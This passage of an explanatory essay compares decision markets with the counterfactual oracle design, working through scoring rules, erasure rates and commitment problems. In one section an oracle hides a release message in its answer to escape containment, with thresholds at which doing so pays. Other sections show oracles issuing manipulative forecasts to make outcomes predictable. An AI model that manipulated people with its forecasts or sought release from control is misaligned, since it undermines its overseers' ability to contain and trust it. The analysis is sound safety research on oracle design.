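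The manager must therefore sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. The chance of this can be as small as the manager likes, but it must be above zero for every possible final table, including tables that make one developer look hopeless. With a single expert, the requirement is only slightly weaker. The 2014 article shows that a strictly proper arrangement may then give an action no chance after certain exceptional forecasts, but there are always other forecasts arbitrarily close to these after which every action has some chance.

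Theorem 3 describes what the possible scores look like. If there are n actions and the score is differentiable, a market with full support is strictly proper exactly when the score has the form

S = [G(P) − G′(P) : P + n · G′_{a,o}(P)] / (n · d_a)

for some strictly convex function G. Dividing an ordinary score by d_a is the simplest case, but there are others. If G is the sum of the squares of all the forecasts, the payment depends on the forecasts for both developers, whichever one the manager hires. In all these markets, the expected score of a report does not depend on the final probabilities, and the payment for a given action and outcome is larger when the action was less likely.

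The 2014 article removes the condition that the score be differentiable. Its general formula matches Chen and Kash's formula for a single expert, except that it divides by the final probabilities instead of the probabilities that the expert's own report would produce. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) derived a broader theorem that covers these scores as well as ordinary scoring rules and truthful auctions.

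### The cost of making bad actions rare

By the expert's figures, hiring A 5% of the time lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79.5%. A manager who wants a smaller loss can hire A one time in a thousand, but then has to multiply the score by 1,000 whenever A is hired.

If both forecasts start at 50%, the experts together can earn at most 0.25 under the quadratic score before the division. The manager then pays at most 5 if every developer has at least a 5% chance of being chosen. That maximum rises to 25 if the minimum chance is 1%, and to 250 if it is 0.1%. Chen and colleagues show more generally, as a corollary of Theorem 3, that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

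The average payment does not change, because the probabilities cancel there too. A risk-neutral manager would therefore put as much probability on the preferred action as the budget allows, and Chen and colleagues show how to calculate this. For each action, the manager divides the largest payment that the final forecasts could require, before any adjustment for the action's probability, by the budget. The result is the smallest probability that keeps payments for that action within the budget. The remaining probability goes to the preferred action.

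For example, suppose that the forecasts move from 50% each to 70% for A and 80% for B, and the budget is 4. The largest payments before the division are 0.16 for A and 0.21 for B, so the smallest affordable probabilities are 4% and 5.25%. The manager gives the remaining probability to B, and so hires B with probability 96%. With a budget below 0.37, the two minimums would add up to more than 100%, and the manager could not afford any decision rule. If an action's forecast ends where it started, this formula gives a minimum of zero, so the manager also needs to set a small positive minimum to keep full support.

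### What the theorems assume

The experts must be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payment. This is a demanding assumption when payments are rare and large. In the example with 95% and 5%, the honest expert usually receives nothing, because the manager hires B. The expert gains 1.4 with probability 3.5%, if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and loses 2.6 with probability 1.5%, if the manager hires A and A is late. If the manager hired A only one time in a thousand, the possible gain would be 70 and the possible loss 130, with the same average payment of 0.01. Many people would probably refuse to take part.

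The experts must also have no outside stake in the decision. A friend of developer A might pay the expert if A gets the job. The lie raises A's chance from 5% to 95% and costs the expert 0.0121, so a payment of 0.014 makes it worthwhile. Boutilier (2012) proposed compensating an expert for its loss when the decision maker takes an action the expert likes less. In Boutilier's model, though, the expert predicts something that does not depend on the action, so the result does not carry over directly to hiring.

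The strict incentive to be honest applies only to each report taken alone. An expert who can report twice may do better by first misleading the others and then earning a reward for correcting their mistakes. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness, but researchers have shown that under certain conditions their forecasts still end up including everything the traders know. According to the 2014 article, these results also apply to decision markets if what each expert knows about one action is independent of the results of the other actions. It was still an open question whether they apply when knowledge about A also bears on B, as it would if both developers depended on the same unreliable supplier.

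Finally, a report must affect the outcome only by changing which action the decision maker takes. If B hears about a forecast of 69% and becomes discouraged, the forecast is performative again, and dividing by the probability of hiring B does not correct for this. The experts also must not influence the outcome by other means. Chen and Kash mention employees who bet on a product's launch date and can delay the launch. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) designed separate scoring rules for such cases.

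The experts do not need to know the decision rule in advance. The decision maker can even choose each action's probability after seeing the final forecasts, as long as the experts trust that every action will have a real chance of being taken.

### Trading shares instead of reporting probabilities

Most people who use prediction markets buy and sell shares rather than state a full set of probabilities. A typical share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a forecast of 60%. An automated market maker can sell these shares at prices that rise as people buy. Every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching price formula, under which a trader who moves the price from 60 to 70 cents receives the same payoff as an expert who moves the forecast from 60% to 70%.

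Chen and colleagues expected decision markets to need awkward shares, with either a varying payout or a large upfront cost. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, worked out a version with varying payouts. A share in "A finishes on time" pays 1/d_A dollars if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and nothing otherwise, where d_A is the probability that the manager hires A. If that probability is 5%, the share pays $20. A trader who thinks A would have a 70% chance of finishing on time if hired values the share at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20 = 70 cents, and will buy it at 60 cents. The hiring probability cancels, as in Theorem 1. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that if a share's payout may depend only on the action, 1/d_a is the only payout that always gives traders the same expected payoff as the market based on scores.

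The actual payoffs differ, however. In Hanson's market, traders get their money back if the manager does not hire the developer they bet on, whereas here they lose it. Wang and Pfeiffer describe the difference as a fair lottery ticket that comes with each purchase. The ticket costs some amount and returns that amount divided by d_a if the decision maker takes action a.

The lottery moves risk from the traders to whoever runs the market. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, with a logarithmic score, a trader moves the forecast for one action from 50% to 88% and shifts the forecast for the other from 50% to 73%. If the first action has a 5% chance, the formulas give these worst cases:

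| Type of market | Trader's largest loss | Market creator's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Shares | 2.05 | 37.9 |

A trader who only buys shares can never lose more than their price, however unlikely the action. But the market creator cannot know its largest loss in advance, because there is no limit on how many shares traders might buy in an unlikely action. Scores do have a limit, which depends on the smallest probability.

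An insurer could take over this risk. Wang (2020) had already suggested a risk-neutral third party for this in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*. In the later design, the insurer sells bundles of one share in each possible outcome of an action. A bundle pays out if the decision maker takes the action, whatever the outcome, so it is a bet on the draw alone and does not change the forecasts. With enough of this insurance, the market creator knows before the draw how much it could lose at most, and can afford to make bad actions rarer. Wang and Pfeiffer admit that real insurers would probably want a fee.

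There is little evidence on how people would trade in such a market. Jian and Sami found in laboratory experiments that score-based and share-based prediction markets performed similarly, but in 2021 Wang and Pfeiffer knew of no such comparison for decision markets. Their later work uses simulated traders. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) use strictly proper decision scoring rules to pay learning agents in a contextual bandit problem, a repeated choice in which the decision maker gets some information about each situation but sees only the reward of the action it takes. Software that maximises its average score is risk-neutral. People who must accept a 96.5% chance of losing 60 cents for a 3.5% chance of $20 may behave quite differently, even when they think the bet is a good one.

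## Is an erasure event a randomized decision rule?

The erasure draw fits the definition of a decision rule. Alice has two actions, hiding the oracle's answer and reading it, and she takes them with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. Her rule is unusual only because these probabilities don't depend on the oracle's answer. It has full support if 0 < ε < 1.

### The oracle's reward as a market payment

In a decision market for these two actions, an expert would forecast h, the probability of the event if Alice hides the answer, and r, the probability if she reads it. Under the construction of Chen and colleagues, the expert would earn s(y, h)/ε after Alice hides the answer and s(y, r)/(1 − ε) after she reads it, where s is a strictly proper scoring rule and y is the outcome.

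The counterfactual oracle reports only h. To turn the market into the oracle's scheme, Alice keeps the payment of s(y, h)/ε for hiding and pays zero for reading. The expected payment is then

ε · 𝔼(s(y, h)/ε | hidden) + (1 − ε) · 0 = 𝔼(s(y, h) | hidden).

The erasure rate cancels, and because s is strictly proper, the honest h earns more than any other answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't divide by ε, so at an erasure rate of 1% their reward for every answer is a hundredth of this one.

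This payment gives the oracle no reason to be honest about r. If Alice asked for r as well, the oracle could report any number without changing its payment. In the general formula of Chen and colleagues, this corresponds to a function G that curves upwards in h but is flat in r. Since G is convex but not strictly convex, reporting both forecasts honestly maximizes the expected payment, but so does any report in which the hidden forecast is honest.

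Now suppose that ε is zero, so Alice reads every answer. Two oracles agree about how depositors would react to every possible forecast of the bank's failure. If no forecast were published, however, one oracle thinks the bank would fail with probability 0.2, and the other thinks 0.6. This disagreement doesn't affect the reward either oracle expects, because Alice will read whatever they answer. The same answer is therefore best for both, and no reward rule can get 0.2 from one and 0.6 from the other. Chen and colleagues use the same argument about a developer whom the manager never hires. It works here even though the answer affects the depositors, because both oracles expect the same reactions.

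With a single expert, a decision maker can sometimes safely give an action zero probability after a few exceptional forecasts. Alice can't make such exceptions because her erasure rate doesn't vary with the answer. It is either positive for all answers or zero for all of them.

### A draw that ignores the forecasts

A decision market must divide the score by the probability of the action, because an expert can change that probability by changing the forecast. The oracle has no influence on ε, so dividing by ε only changes the size of the reward. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary strictly proper score is enough when the decision rule is constant.

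When the project manager hired the better-looking developer 95% of the time and paid an ordinary score, an expert earned more by lying about B than by being honest. Suppose instead that the manager hires B 95% of the time whatever the forecasts are. Honesty now earns the expert 0.0005 on average, even though the score is not divided by the probability of the hire. The lie loses 0.011, because it no longer gets A hired and the manager will almost certainly discover the error about B.

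A manager who ignores the forecasts when hiring has no use for a decision market. Alice can ignore them in her draw because she isn't using them to decide whether to read the answer. She uses the answer afterwards, in the episodes that carry no reward. The oracle's scheme separates testing a forecast from using it, while a decision market does both with the same action.

The division would matter again if Alice let the answer affect the erasure rate. Suppose she wants to avoid losing alarming answers about the bank, so she hides 1% of the forecasts up to 0.5 but only 0.1% of the higher ones. An honest forecast of 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016. A false alarm of 0.51 has a larger expected error, about 0.256, but Alice tests it so rarely that its expected penalty is only about 0.00026, so the oracle would report 0.51. If the automatic system divides each score by the erasure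 rate for that answer, the expected penalties become 0.16 and 0.256, and the honest forecast has the lower one. A designer could therefore use the market's formula to let the erasure rate depend on the answer, provided that every answer keeps some chance of erasure.

### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

The market theorems of Chen and colleagues don't apply when a forecast affects the outcome directly, so they cover erased episodes, where nobody sees the forecast, but not episodes where someone reads it.

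Suppose Alice does reward the oracle for a forecast she reads, and publishes r. After the division by 1 − ε, the oracle faces the same expected error as the bank's original forecaster and does best by announcing 0 or 1, because the division corrects for how often Alice reads the answer but cannot correct for how the depositors respond to it.

It doesn't help to keep r secret. Suppose Alice publishes only h, and the oracle privately states r, its forecast of what will happen once depositors have read h. The oracle then has every reason to be honest about r, which is 0.1 + 0.8h. But it can also choose h to make the bank's fate easier to predict. Its total expected squared error for the two forecasts is

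(h − 0.2)² + 0.16 + (0.1 + 0.8h)(0.9 − 0.8h) = 0.29 + 0.24h + 0.36h².

The total error is lowest at h = 0, so the oracle would tell depositors that the bank is certain to survive. But a bank with no published forecast fails one time in five. The honest answer of 0.2 has a total error of about 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the false one. Rewarding the second forecast distorts the first, so the reward of zero in read episodes is necessary, not just a way to save effort.

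Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecast's influence with a function f, which gives the probability of the outcome for each forecast the expert might announce. In their terms, a decision maker who randomizes as Chen and colleagues propose is manipulating f. An erasure is an extreme case of this because it makes f constant. For the bank, f(q) is 0.1 + 0.8q when people read the forecast and 0.2 when nobody does, and the oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads it.

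The two schemes' forecasts also differ in how useful they are. A manager who sees 80% for B usually hires B, and B then finishes on time with probability 80%. Alice's oracle forecasts what happens in a case that occurs in one episode out of a hundred. She uses that forecast in the other 99, where the depositors' reaction makes the forecast slightly too low.

### Questions about treatments

Some questions require the market's kind of randomization as well as the oracle's. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Hiding the answer stops it from influencing the outcome, but someone still has to produce an outcome that the automatic system can score.

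Suppose a hospital has ten treatments for a disease and asks the oracle for the chance of recovery under each. After an erasure, the doctors haven't seen the forecasts and give their usual treatment. The automatic system can score the forecast for that treatment, but it has no outcomes to score the other nine against. No reward can then make the oracle report those nine honestly, by the argument about two oracles with different beliefs. Even though the hospital's erasure rate is above zero, it is in the same position as a manager who never hires developer A.

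The remedy is to draw one of the ten treatments at random after an erasure. The hospital gives that treatment, and the automatic system scores the forecast for it. If the erasure rate is 1% and each treatment is equally likely to be drawn, the hospital tests each treatment about once per 1,000 questions. The system would multiply the score by 1,000 to cancel the probabilities of the erasure and the draw. The oracle's expected reward would then be the sum of ten separate scores, as if the hospital had tried every treatment on the same patient.

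The second draw also ignores the forecasts, so this multiplication is optional. The hospital could test a risky treatment less often than the others without giving the oracle an incentive to misreport its forecast for that treatment. The oracle would just learn about that treatment more slowly.

If doctors choose the treatment in erased episodes, the oracle's forecasts can be biased even after all ten treatments have been tried, because doctors may act on information the oracle lacks. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and a strong drug cures 40% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones. If doctors give the drug only to severe cases, an oracle that can't tell the cases apart learns to forecast 40%. With a random draw, it would learn the correct average of 65%. Randomized medical trials avoid the same bias in the same way.

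Testing treatments brings back the problem that made decision markets unattractive, which is that some patients get worse treatments. Nine out of ten erased episodes give a patient something other than the best treatment, so at an erasure rate of 1% this happens to 0.9% of all patients. If the best treatment cures 80% and the others cure 60% on average, the overall cure rate falls by about 0.18 percentage points. The average loss is small, but it falls entirely on a few people, and one of the ten treatments might be dangerous. Hudson proves that when several forecasters compete, a decision maker can limit the draw to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the true probabilities. The forecasts for those actions still have to be honest, and no patient has to be given the dangerous treatment.

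Armstrong and O'Rourke use a random action once, for their low-bandwidth oracle rather than the counterfactual oracle. They want to ask the low-bandwidth oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Judging a project's success requires a comparison, so they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward is how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

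This resembles a decision market, but the random project is there to give people a standard for judging success. It doesn't give the oracle a reason to forecast honestly, because the oracle makes no forecast for the projects it rejects. Suppose three projects are worth 10, 6 and 2. If the oracle names the best one, the random alternative is worth 4 on average, so the expected reward is 10 − 4 = 6. Naming the middle project earns 0 on average, and naming the worst earns −6. Rewarding the oracle with only the value of its own choice would put the three answers in the same order. In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues likewise found that a decision maker who asks a single expert only for a recommendation can follow it every time, as long as the expert's payment ranks the results in the order the decision maker prefers.

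### What the randomness costs

The oracle learns slowly when erasures are rare. If it needs 5,000 scored episodes to become accurate, Alice has to ask 500,000 questions at an erasure rate of 1%. The graph of Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies counts only erased episodes, so it doesn't show this delay. In the hospital, the same 500,000 questions would produce only about 500 tests of each treatment.

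The table shows how the burden grows as erasures become rarer. The last column is for an oracle that honestly reports 0.2 for the bank, with each score divided by the erasure rate.

| Erasure rate | Questions for 5,000 scored episodes | Answers that nobody reads | Standard deviation of the reward per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 2.88 |
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 9.12 |

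The average reward is −0.16 in every row, so at low erasure rates the swings in reward are far larger than the average. This is less serious for an oracle than it looks, because its developers can leave out the division and train it on the erased episodes with the ordinary score, whose standard deviation is 0.24 at any erasure rate, though they still have to wait for enough erased episodes.

Traders in a decision market can't ignore the swings, because the swings are in money. A manager who makes bad hires rarer must promise larger payments, while Alice can multiply a number in a computer by 1,000 for free.

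The third column also shows that a manager who lowers the chance of hiring the worse developer from 5% to 0.1% makes fewer bad hires, whereas Alice loses 5,000 answers whatever erasure rate she picks. The oracle needs 5,000 scored episodes to become accurate, and she must not read any of those answers, so a lower rate only spreads the losses over more questions. Once the oracle is accurate, a lower rate does save answers, but the oracle takes longer to adjust when the world changes.

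Alice can speed up the learning by asking many questions in each episode. With 100 questions per episode, she needs only 50 erased episodes to get 5,000 scores, which takes about 5,000 episodes at an erasure rate of 1%. But she then loses 100 answers in each erased episode. The scores may also be much less informative than 5,000 independent ones. If all 100 questions are about banks in the same week, one panic could decide most of the outcomes.

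In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes say the main drawback of this training is that it is expensive and slow, and that developers also give up chances to learn from all the other episodes. Hudson raises the same objection to decision markets when the forecaster is a machine learning system, because arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

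A market of human experts mostly avoids this problem. The experts already have beliefs and understand how the payments work, so the incentive can work on a single occasion, even if the manager then hires the favourite and never tests the other forecast. The incentive could also work this way for a counterfactual oracle that already knew its reward and deliberately pursued it, which is how Armstrong and O'Rourke model it. But an oracle that is still learning by trial and error can't benefit from a test that hasn't happened yet.

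### Did one idea come from the other?

Chen and colleagues published their theorems in 2011, six years before the counterfactual oracle paper, so Armstrong and O'Rourke could have drawn on them. But Armstrong and O'Rourke cite no work on decision markets among their 19 references, most of which are about AI. The only reference they share with the 2011 paper is a 2007 article by Gneiting and Raftery on proper scoring rules, which probably explains why both groups build their rewards from convex functions. That article deals with forecasts that don't affect what happens, so it is an unlikely source for the idea of hiding answers or choosing actions at random.

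Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) and Hudson both discuss the oracle and decision market research, but neither connects erasure to random choice. Oesterheld and colleagues cover the two topics in neighbouring paragraphs. They describe the oracle research as trying to remove the forecast's influence, and the decision market research as setting incentives for someone who will act on the forecast. In a single review of earlier research, Hudson cites the oracle paper as the origin of the worry that predictions affect outcomes, and the decision market paper as a way to get honest conditional forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) credits Armstrong and O'Rourke for the erasure design and changes it so that the erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world.

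There is no record of either group borrowing from the other, though an undocumented influence is possible. Their methods are similar in structure, in that both groups wanted honest forecasts about a situation that would otherwise never arise, and both used randomization to make it arise occasionally. Chen and colleagues did this because they needed every action to have a chance of producing an outcome they could check, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke already had outcomes to check but needed some that the oracle's answer had not influenced.

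## Who keeps the promise to act at random or to leave the answer unread?

Both schemes need a commitment, a binding promise to follow a rule even when breaking it becomes tempting. The project manager promises to sometimes hire the developer with the worse forecast, and Alice promises to leave some of the oracle's answers unread. The proofs assume that both keep their promises. If the experts or the oracle doubt this, their incentives change, and one can calculate how much doubt each scheme can tolerate.

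### The manager after the market closes

The experts have already reported by the time the manager makes the random draw. The promise existed only to make those reports honest, so keeping it now does nothing for this decision. Suppose the final forecasts are 70% for A and 80% for B, and the draw picks A. Hiring A instead of B lowers the chance of finishing on time by 10 percentage points. It also raises the expected payments, because the manager divides the score by A's 5% chance of getting the job. An expert who moved A's forecast from 60% to 70% can expect 0.2 if the manager hires A, and gets nothing if the manager hires B.

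A manager who makes many such decisions has a reason to keep the promise, since experts will stop trusting one who doesn't. But outsiders need a long record to notice. If the promised chance is 5% and the worse-looking developer never gets the job, outsiders must see 59 decisions before the probability that the record arose by luck falls below 5%. If the promised chance is 0.1%, they must see about 3,000.

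Let c be the probability, in the experts' eyes, that the manager keeps the promise. With probability c the manager draws at 95% and 5%, and otherwise simply hires the favourite. The other developer then gets the job with probability 0.05c, and the favourite with probability 1 − 0.05c. The payments still divide by the promised 0.05 and 0.95. The last expert believes 70% and 80%, and the market says 60% and 80%. Reporting honestly earns

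(0.05c / 0.05) · 0.01 = 0.01c.

Falsely lowering B to 69% makes A the favourite and earns

[(1 − 0.05c) / 0.95] · 0.01 − (0.05c / 0.05) · 0.0121 ≈ 0.0105 − 0.0126c.

The two are equal when c is about 0.47, and below that the expert does better by lying. The expert's best lie is a different one, which moves both forecasts to almost the same figure, with A just ahead. It beats honesty once c falls below about 0.63. At that threshold, the figure is 74%.

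| Probability c that the manager keeps the promise | Expected payment for honesty | Lie: A 70%, B 69% | Best available lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | −0.0021 | 0.0050 |
| 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.0004 | 0.0056 |
| 0.6 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |
| 0.4 | 0.0040 | 0.0055 | 0.0074 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |

So this market still works under quite a lot of doubt, but when the decision is closer, less doubt is enough to make lying profitable. If the expert believes 78% for A and 80% for B, and the market has A at 68%, lying becomes profitable once c drops below about 0.98. The manager loses little in that case, because the wrong developer is only 2 percentage points worse.

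Promising a smaller chance doesn't make the promise easier to believe. With 0.1% instead of 5%, the best lie still beats an honest report when c is below about 0.62. The problem is the gap between the probability that the manager promises and the one that the experts believe. If the manager promises 5% and everybody puts c at 0.4, A's real chance is 2%. A manager who promised 2%, divided the scores by 0.02 and 0.98, and kept the promise would get honest reports, so promising a small chance that experts believe works better than promising a larger one they doubt.

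Doubt does more harm when traders buy shares, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's design. A share in "A finishes on time" costs 60 cents and pays $20 if the manager hires A and A is on time. While B remains the favourite, the expert values this share at 0.05c × 0.7 × $20, or 70c cents, and so won't buy even one unless c is above 0.86. Below that, A's price stays at 60 cents, although the expert knows it is too low.

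### The oracle's users and the hidden answer

Alice most wants to read the hidden answer when the question is important. If the bank looks as if it might fail and the draw hides the forecast, she may be tempted to open it anyway.

Suppose that a hidden answer reaches the depositors with probability δ while the automatic system is still waiting for the outcome. The expected squared error of an answer q in erased episodes becomes

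(1 − δ) · [(q − 0.2)² + 0.16] + δ · (0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²).

The first part is the error if the answer stays hidden, and the second is the error if depositors react to it. For δ below 0.4, the sum is lowest at

q = (0.4 − δ) / (2 − 3.2δ).

With no leaks, the best report is 0.200. A 1% leak lowers it to 0.198, a 10% leak to about 0.179 and a 30% leak to 0.096. At 40% or more, the oracle does best by reporting that the bank is certain to survive. The error always understates the risk, because a low forecast calms depositors and makes the outcome more predictable.

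The oracle's forecast therefore moves away from the truth gradually, whereas the market's expert stays honest up to a point and then tells a large lie. But an average leak rate can hide a much higher rate on some questions. If 2% of the erased questions are urgent and Alice's staff open half of those answers, the average is only 1%. An oracle that can recognise urgent questions faces a 50% leak rate on them, and will report zero for the bank.

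Alice could avoid this by building an exception into the protocol. Before anyone opens an erased answer, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and ends the episode, just as it does when people read the answer normally. As long as she decides to override without knowing the answer, this only lowers the erasure rate, and the best report remains 0.2 at any rate above zero. The manager can't make unannounced exceptions, because the market's payments are right only for the promised probabilities.

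The override still causes trouble if Alice uses it for all urgent questions, because their answers are then never erased. If the oracle can distinguish urgent questions from the rest, it gets no reward for answering them well. If only Alice can, the training data become biased. Suppose she hears rumours about a third of all banks, and the oracle has no information about the rumours. With no published forecast, 40% of the banks with rumours fail and 10% of the others do, for an average of 20%. If Alice always overrides the erasure when she has heard a rumour, the system scores only forecasts for banks without rumours. The oracle therefore learns to forecast 10%, and Alice reads that figure even for a bank whose risk is 40%.

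### When a leak could free the oracle

The bank calculation applies to an oracle that maximizes only its forecasting score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model, the oracle earns the highest possible reward, M, if a message frees it. Suppose the automatic system gives the release message a squared error of 1, the worst possible. An honest answer has an expected error of 0.16. Sending the message therefore lowers the oracle's expected score by about 0.84 but gains it M with probability δ, so the oracle does better by sending it whenever δ exceeds about 0.84/M. That threshold is less than one leak per thousand erasures if M is 1,000, and less than one per million if M is a million.

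A cap on the reward would change this a great deal. If the oracle, even after its release, could never get more than the zero that a perfect forecast earns, sending the message would benefit it only if leaks were at least about 89% likely. But nobody can be sure that a cap would survive the oracle's release. An oracle that may write text could also give an honest figure and add the release message underneath. The message would then not reduce its reward, so any chance of a leak would make sending it worthwhile. Alice can make this harder by accepting only a short number.

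The two cases call for different levels of security. Someone worried about a slightly biased forecast can accept a leak rate of 1%, but for someone who takes the pessimistic model literally, any rate that a human organisation could measure is too high.

### Why an erased question must not go to a second oracle

Alice could also leave the hidden answer unread and ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. The first oracle earns its reward when its answer is erased, and if it predicts that Alice will then ask a second oracle, it will forecast a world in which she reads the second oracle's answer. In their notation, it reports 𝔼(F | E₁), while Alice wants 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are erased.

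In the bank example, the second oracle reports 0.2 if nobody will consult a third. Alice almost certainly reads this, the depositors react, and the bank fails with probability 0.26, so the first oracle reports about 0.26. If Alice would consult a third oracle after a second erasure, the first one's report rises to about 0.31. If her policy is to keep asking until she gets an answer she may read, the only report that is accurate for every oracle is 0.5, the self-consistent forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid. Each oracle has predicted its own erased episode correctly, without manipulating anyone, but Alice's habit of asking again has changed what happens in those episodes.

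Under this rule, Alice may have to wait a year for the outcome with no forecast. In an online discussion of counterfactual oracles, one participant suggested that whoever runs the oracle could take out "erasure insurance" and use the payout to compensate clients after an erasure. Because erasures are rare, the premium would be small. If going without an answer costs a client $1 million and the erasure rate is 1%, a fair premium is $10,000 per question.

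Insurance can cover a client's loss from leaving the answer unread, but the client could take the compensation and then read the answer or consult another oracle. The insurer should therefore pay only if the answer stays hidden until the outcome is known and the client consults no other oracle. This condition would give the insurer a financial reason to check, which nobody else in the scheme has. Insurance works less well for a bank regulator, whose losses fall on the public and are hard to price.

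The same discussion produced a stricter rule. When an oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for N days. The main purpose was to stop harmful messages from passing from one oracle to the next, but the rule also prevents Alice from rephrasing her question and asking again. The insurance money would help clients through the pause.

The share of time lost to pauses depends on how often people use oracles. At an erasure rate of 1% and a horizon of 30 days, one episode a day gives an average of 100 days of use before each 30-day pause, so oracles are available about 77% of the time. With ten episodes a day this falls to 25%, and with a hundred to about 3%. Alice can keep the number of episodes down by putting many questions into each one. But the pause also depends on a promise, and a broader one, because people who had nothing to do with the erased question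 must give up their own forecasts.

### Proposals for real decision markets

Organisations now use decision markets, so who carries out the random choice has become a practical question. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson reports that MetaDAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), had been using them for key decisions for about a year and had signed up other DAOs. A DAO runs partly through programs on a blockchain. Futarchy is Hanson's name for governing an organisation by decision markets.

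Most of the recent interest in randomness comes from a concern other than lying experts. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes "decision selection bias", which arises when information that appears after traders set prices influences the decision. For example, the price of a company's shares "if the board fires the chief executive" partly reflects what the board must have learned to make it fire them. Alice creates the same bias when she exempts the banks she has heard rumours about.

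In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) proposed rolling a 20-sided die. On any result from 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker does as they like, including following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. This is very close to a counterfactual oracle, because forecasts earn a reward only in cases where nobody acts on them.

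The manager can break this promise in two ways. Suppose a 20 comes up and the manager ignores the coin and hires the favourite. The lie of 70% and 69% then pays if experts put c below about 0.62, so experts must trust the manager more under this scheme than under the one with scores divided by 0.95 and 0.05. If the manager instead cancels every bet before flipping the coin, honesty still pays best, though less often. A cautious organisation could write this into its rules as the only permitted exception, like Alice's override. The manager must cancel before the flip, because cancelling only after an unwanted result would leave the worse-looking action untested.

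The forum post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* would reduce the share of decisions made at random to 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) The post requires the random choice to be transparent, fixed beforehand and independent of the market's data. In the comments, its author suggests that the exchange could run the draw, so traders wouldn't have to place unusual trust in anyone.

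Such rare draws make it expensive to attract traders. An organisation that would normally offer a $10,000 subsidy has to put up $10 million, which it gets back 999 times in 1,000. The post's author expects insurers to cover this for little more than $10,000. One commenter replied that even idle money has a cost. Another suggested running 1,000 markets and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. This would also make enforcement easier, since everyone can see whether the one remaining market led to a random decision.

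In *Decision Selection Bias*, which has a note from January 2026, Hanson prefers to randomise in one direction only. An organisation would randomly reject perhaps 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Randomly keeping the old policy does much less harm than randomly adopting a bad new one, so the organisation is less tempted to break its promise. Hanson says this should give good estimates for rejecting a change, but concedes that the estimates for adopting it may still be biased.

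A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the objection has some force. If the market has an even chance of approving a change, 52.5% of such changes are rejected, and only about one in 21 of those rejections is random. The price "if rejected" would then mostly reflect ordinary rejections. Hanson's rule also lacks full support, because a change that market prices don't favor is never adopted. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, traders then have no strict incentive to be honest about such a change. Hanson says in *Futarchy Details* that this incentive problem is hard to take seriously when many traders compete. That is reasonable for widely shared information, but less so for something that only one trader knows.

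Hanson also does not name anyone who would make the organisation go through with a random rejection. The obvious way around a rejection is to propose the same change again the next week. Suppose that a company's shares would be worth $110 with the change and $100 without it, and traders think that a rejected change has a 90% chance of passing soon afterwards. The price "if rejected" is then $109, and the market shows a benefit of $1 instead of $10. Alice distorts her oracle's forecasts in the same way when she consults a second oracle. Hanson noticed this problem for ordinary rejections and suggested that the organisation first vote through a commitment not to adopt the change for a long time if it fails in the next round. He also considers two levels of rules, with the deeper rules harder to change, as a way to prevent proposals that merely shift wealth between owners. An organisation could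 put its random rejections at the deeper level as well.

For some decisions, no one would believe a promise to act at random. Dynomight discusses a market on whether a no-fly zone over Ukraine would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and hopes that NATO won't make that decision at random. The promise is much easier to believe from a blogger deciding which banned commenters' appeals to read. Dynomight suggests reading every appeal with more than a 25% chance of success according to the market, and one in ten of the rest at random, with the stakes multiplied by ten. An unlucky draw means only a few extra minutes of reading for the blogger, so traders have little reason to doubt the promise.

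### Making the promise binding

The simplest safeguard is to use public random numbers. If the manager agrees to use the first national lottery draw after the market closes, everyone can see which developer it selected. The manager can still refuse to hire A, but can't pretend that the draw selected B. A deposit that the manager forfeits for ignoring the draw adds a financial reason to keep the promise. If finishing on time is worth $1 million to the manager, hiring A instead of B costs $100,000 on average, so the deposit should be more than $100,000 plus the extra payments to the experts.

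A public random number and a deposit do less for an oracle. The number has to appear after the oracle has answered, so that the oracle can't know the draw in advance. Anyone can then use the number to verify that the answer should have been erased, but not that nobody read it. A deposit is of little use to Alice's organisation because reading a file may leave no trace, whereas hiring the wrong developer is public.

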